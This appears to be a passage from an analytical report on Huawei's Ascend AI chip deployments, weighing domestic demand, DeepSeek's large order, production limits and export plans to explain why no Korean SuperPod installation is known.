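The figure had already appeared in reports from Huawei's September conference in Shanghai, but the reports differed on which systems it covered. Xinhua applied it to the whole Ascend series and listed users in industries including the internet, telecoms, finance, education and medicine. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) applied it only to the older Ascend 910C. Both can be correct, because more than 1,000 systems with the 910C would also put the total for the whole series above 1,000.

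Both reports also say that SuperPods with the Ascend 950 had entered commercial use, but neither says how many. If TechNode's version is right, the 950 systems are not included in the 1,000, and there might have been only a few of them in September.

None of the three accounts breaks the total down by country. The example Huawei's employee gave in Seoul was Ruijin Hospital in China, which was the first to use the Atlas 850E, for diagnosing 19 types of cancer, before other hospitals adopted it. Huawei also advertised 4.1 million developers and more than 300 partners for its AI software, but those figures are not specific to Korea either.

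### Whether the 950DT arrived on time

Huawei planned to release the 950DT, the version aimed at training, in the fourth quarter of 2026, but the chip was already in use in China in September. That month, Huawei and state operator China Telecom's Shanghai branch started a liquid-cooled cluster with room for up to 1,024 of the chips, according to ServerNews. The Shantou cluster for foreign users followed in November, and by 1 December DeepSeek was using the 950DT to serve its customers.

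Huawei therefore met its schedule at home, although early volumes may have been low. The Shanghai cluster can hold up to 1,024 chips, but ServerNews does not give the number installed when the cluster opened.

A late chip is therefore unlikely to explain why no Korean installation is known. Huawei could have shipped 950DTs to Seoul in the autumn if it had had a customer and been willing to spare the chips. TechNode reported that Huawei opened a cloud service to overseas customers on 30 November, but this is not evidence of a Korean installation, because Huawei Cloud lists no data centres in Korea.

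### Whether Huawei has chips to spare

Chinese demand for the Ascend 950 is very strong. *China AI compute race enters supernode era* (Li, 2026) reports that cloud companies and AI developers in China are looking for domestic SuperPods because they need more computing power for training and inference. Prices for the 950PR and the 950DT rose during 2026, which suggests buyers wanted more chips than Huawei could deliver.

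DeepSeek's plans show how large a single Chinese order can be. The company intends to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. That is enough to fill 156 SuperPods of the kind Huawei offers in Korea. DeepSeek would use the chips only for inference at first, and they would fill only part of the site, which it wants to expand to about a gigawatt. The timetable depends on how fast Huawei can produce the chips, so even one of its most prominent customers may have to wait.

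The new American rule on remote access could lengthen the queue for Huawei's chips, because companies that can no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad will need other chips, and Huawei is the obvious supplier. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese internet company Tencent, expects the rule to hurt China's AI industry in the short term but speed up the development of Chinese alternatives, ServerNews reports.

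Huawei does not publish its production figures. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, counting older models as well as the 950. Actual output may have differed. There would be fewer finished chips than dies, since each 910C contains two dies. DeepSeek's order alone would take at least a tenth of the dies planned for the year.

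The shortage would not prevent a first sale in Korea. A 1,024-chip SuperPod would use less than 1 per cent of the chips DeepSeek wants, and Huawei could probably set that many aside for a customer willing to appear in its advertising. Regular sales would be harder to supply, because a Korean company that ordered several SuperPods would compete with Chinese customers that buy far more.

Huawei has already reserved some 950DTs for foreign users, but it keeps them in China. The Shantou data centre cost about $150 million, enough to buy only about 4,000 chips at the September price, or about 9,400 at the $16,000 each implied by DeepSeek's order. The real number must be lower, because the sum also had to cover other equipment. Keeping the chips in China is less risky for Huawei than exporting them. If foreign demand is disappointing, the operator can rent the same chips to Chinese companies, whereas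 a SuperPod sold to a Korean data centre is no longer available to anyone else.

Huawei's plan to export Ascend chips has moved slowly elsewhere too. In June 2026 the company was still considering whether to deploy them in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

Supply may improve in 2027. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter and the 960PR in the third, according to TechNode. Once its largest Chinese customers switch to the new chips, Huawei could have more 950s left for export. At first, though, both generations may need the same factory capacity and scarce memory, so Korean buyers might see little improvement until well into the year.
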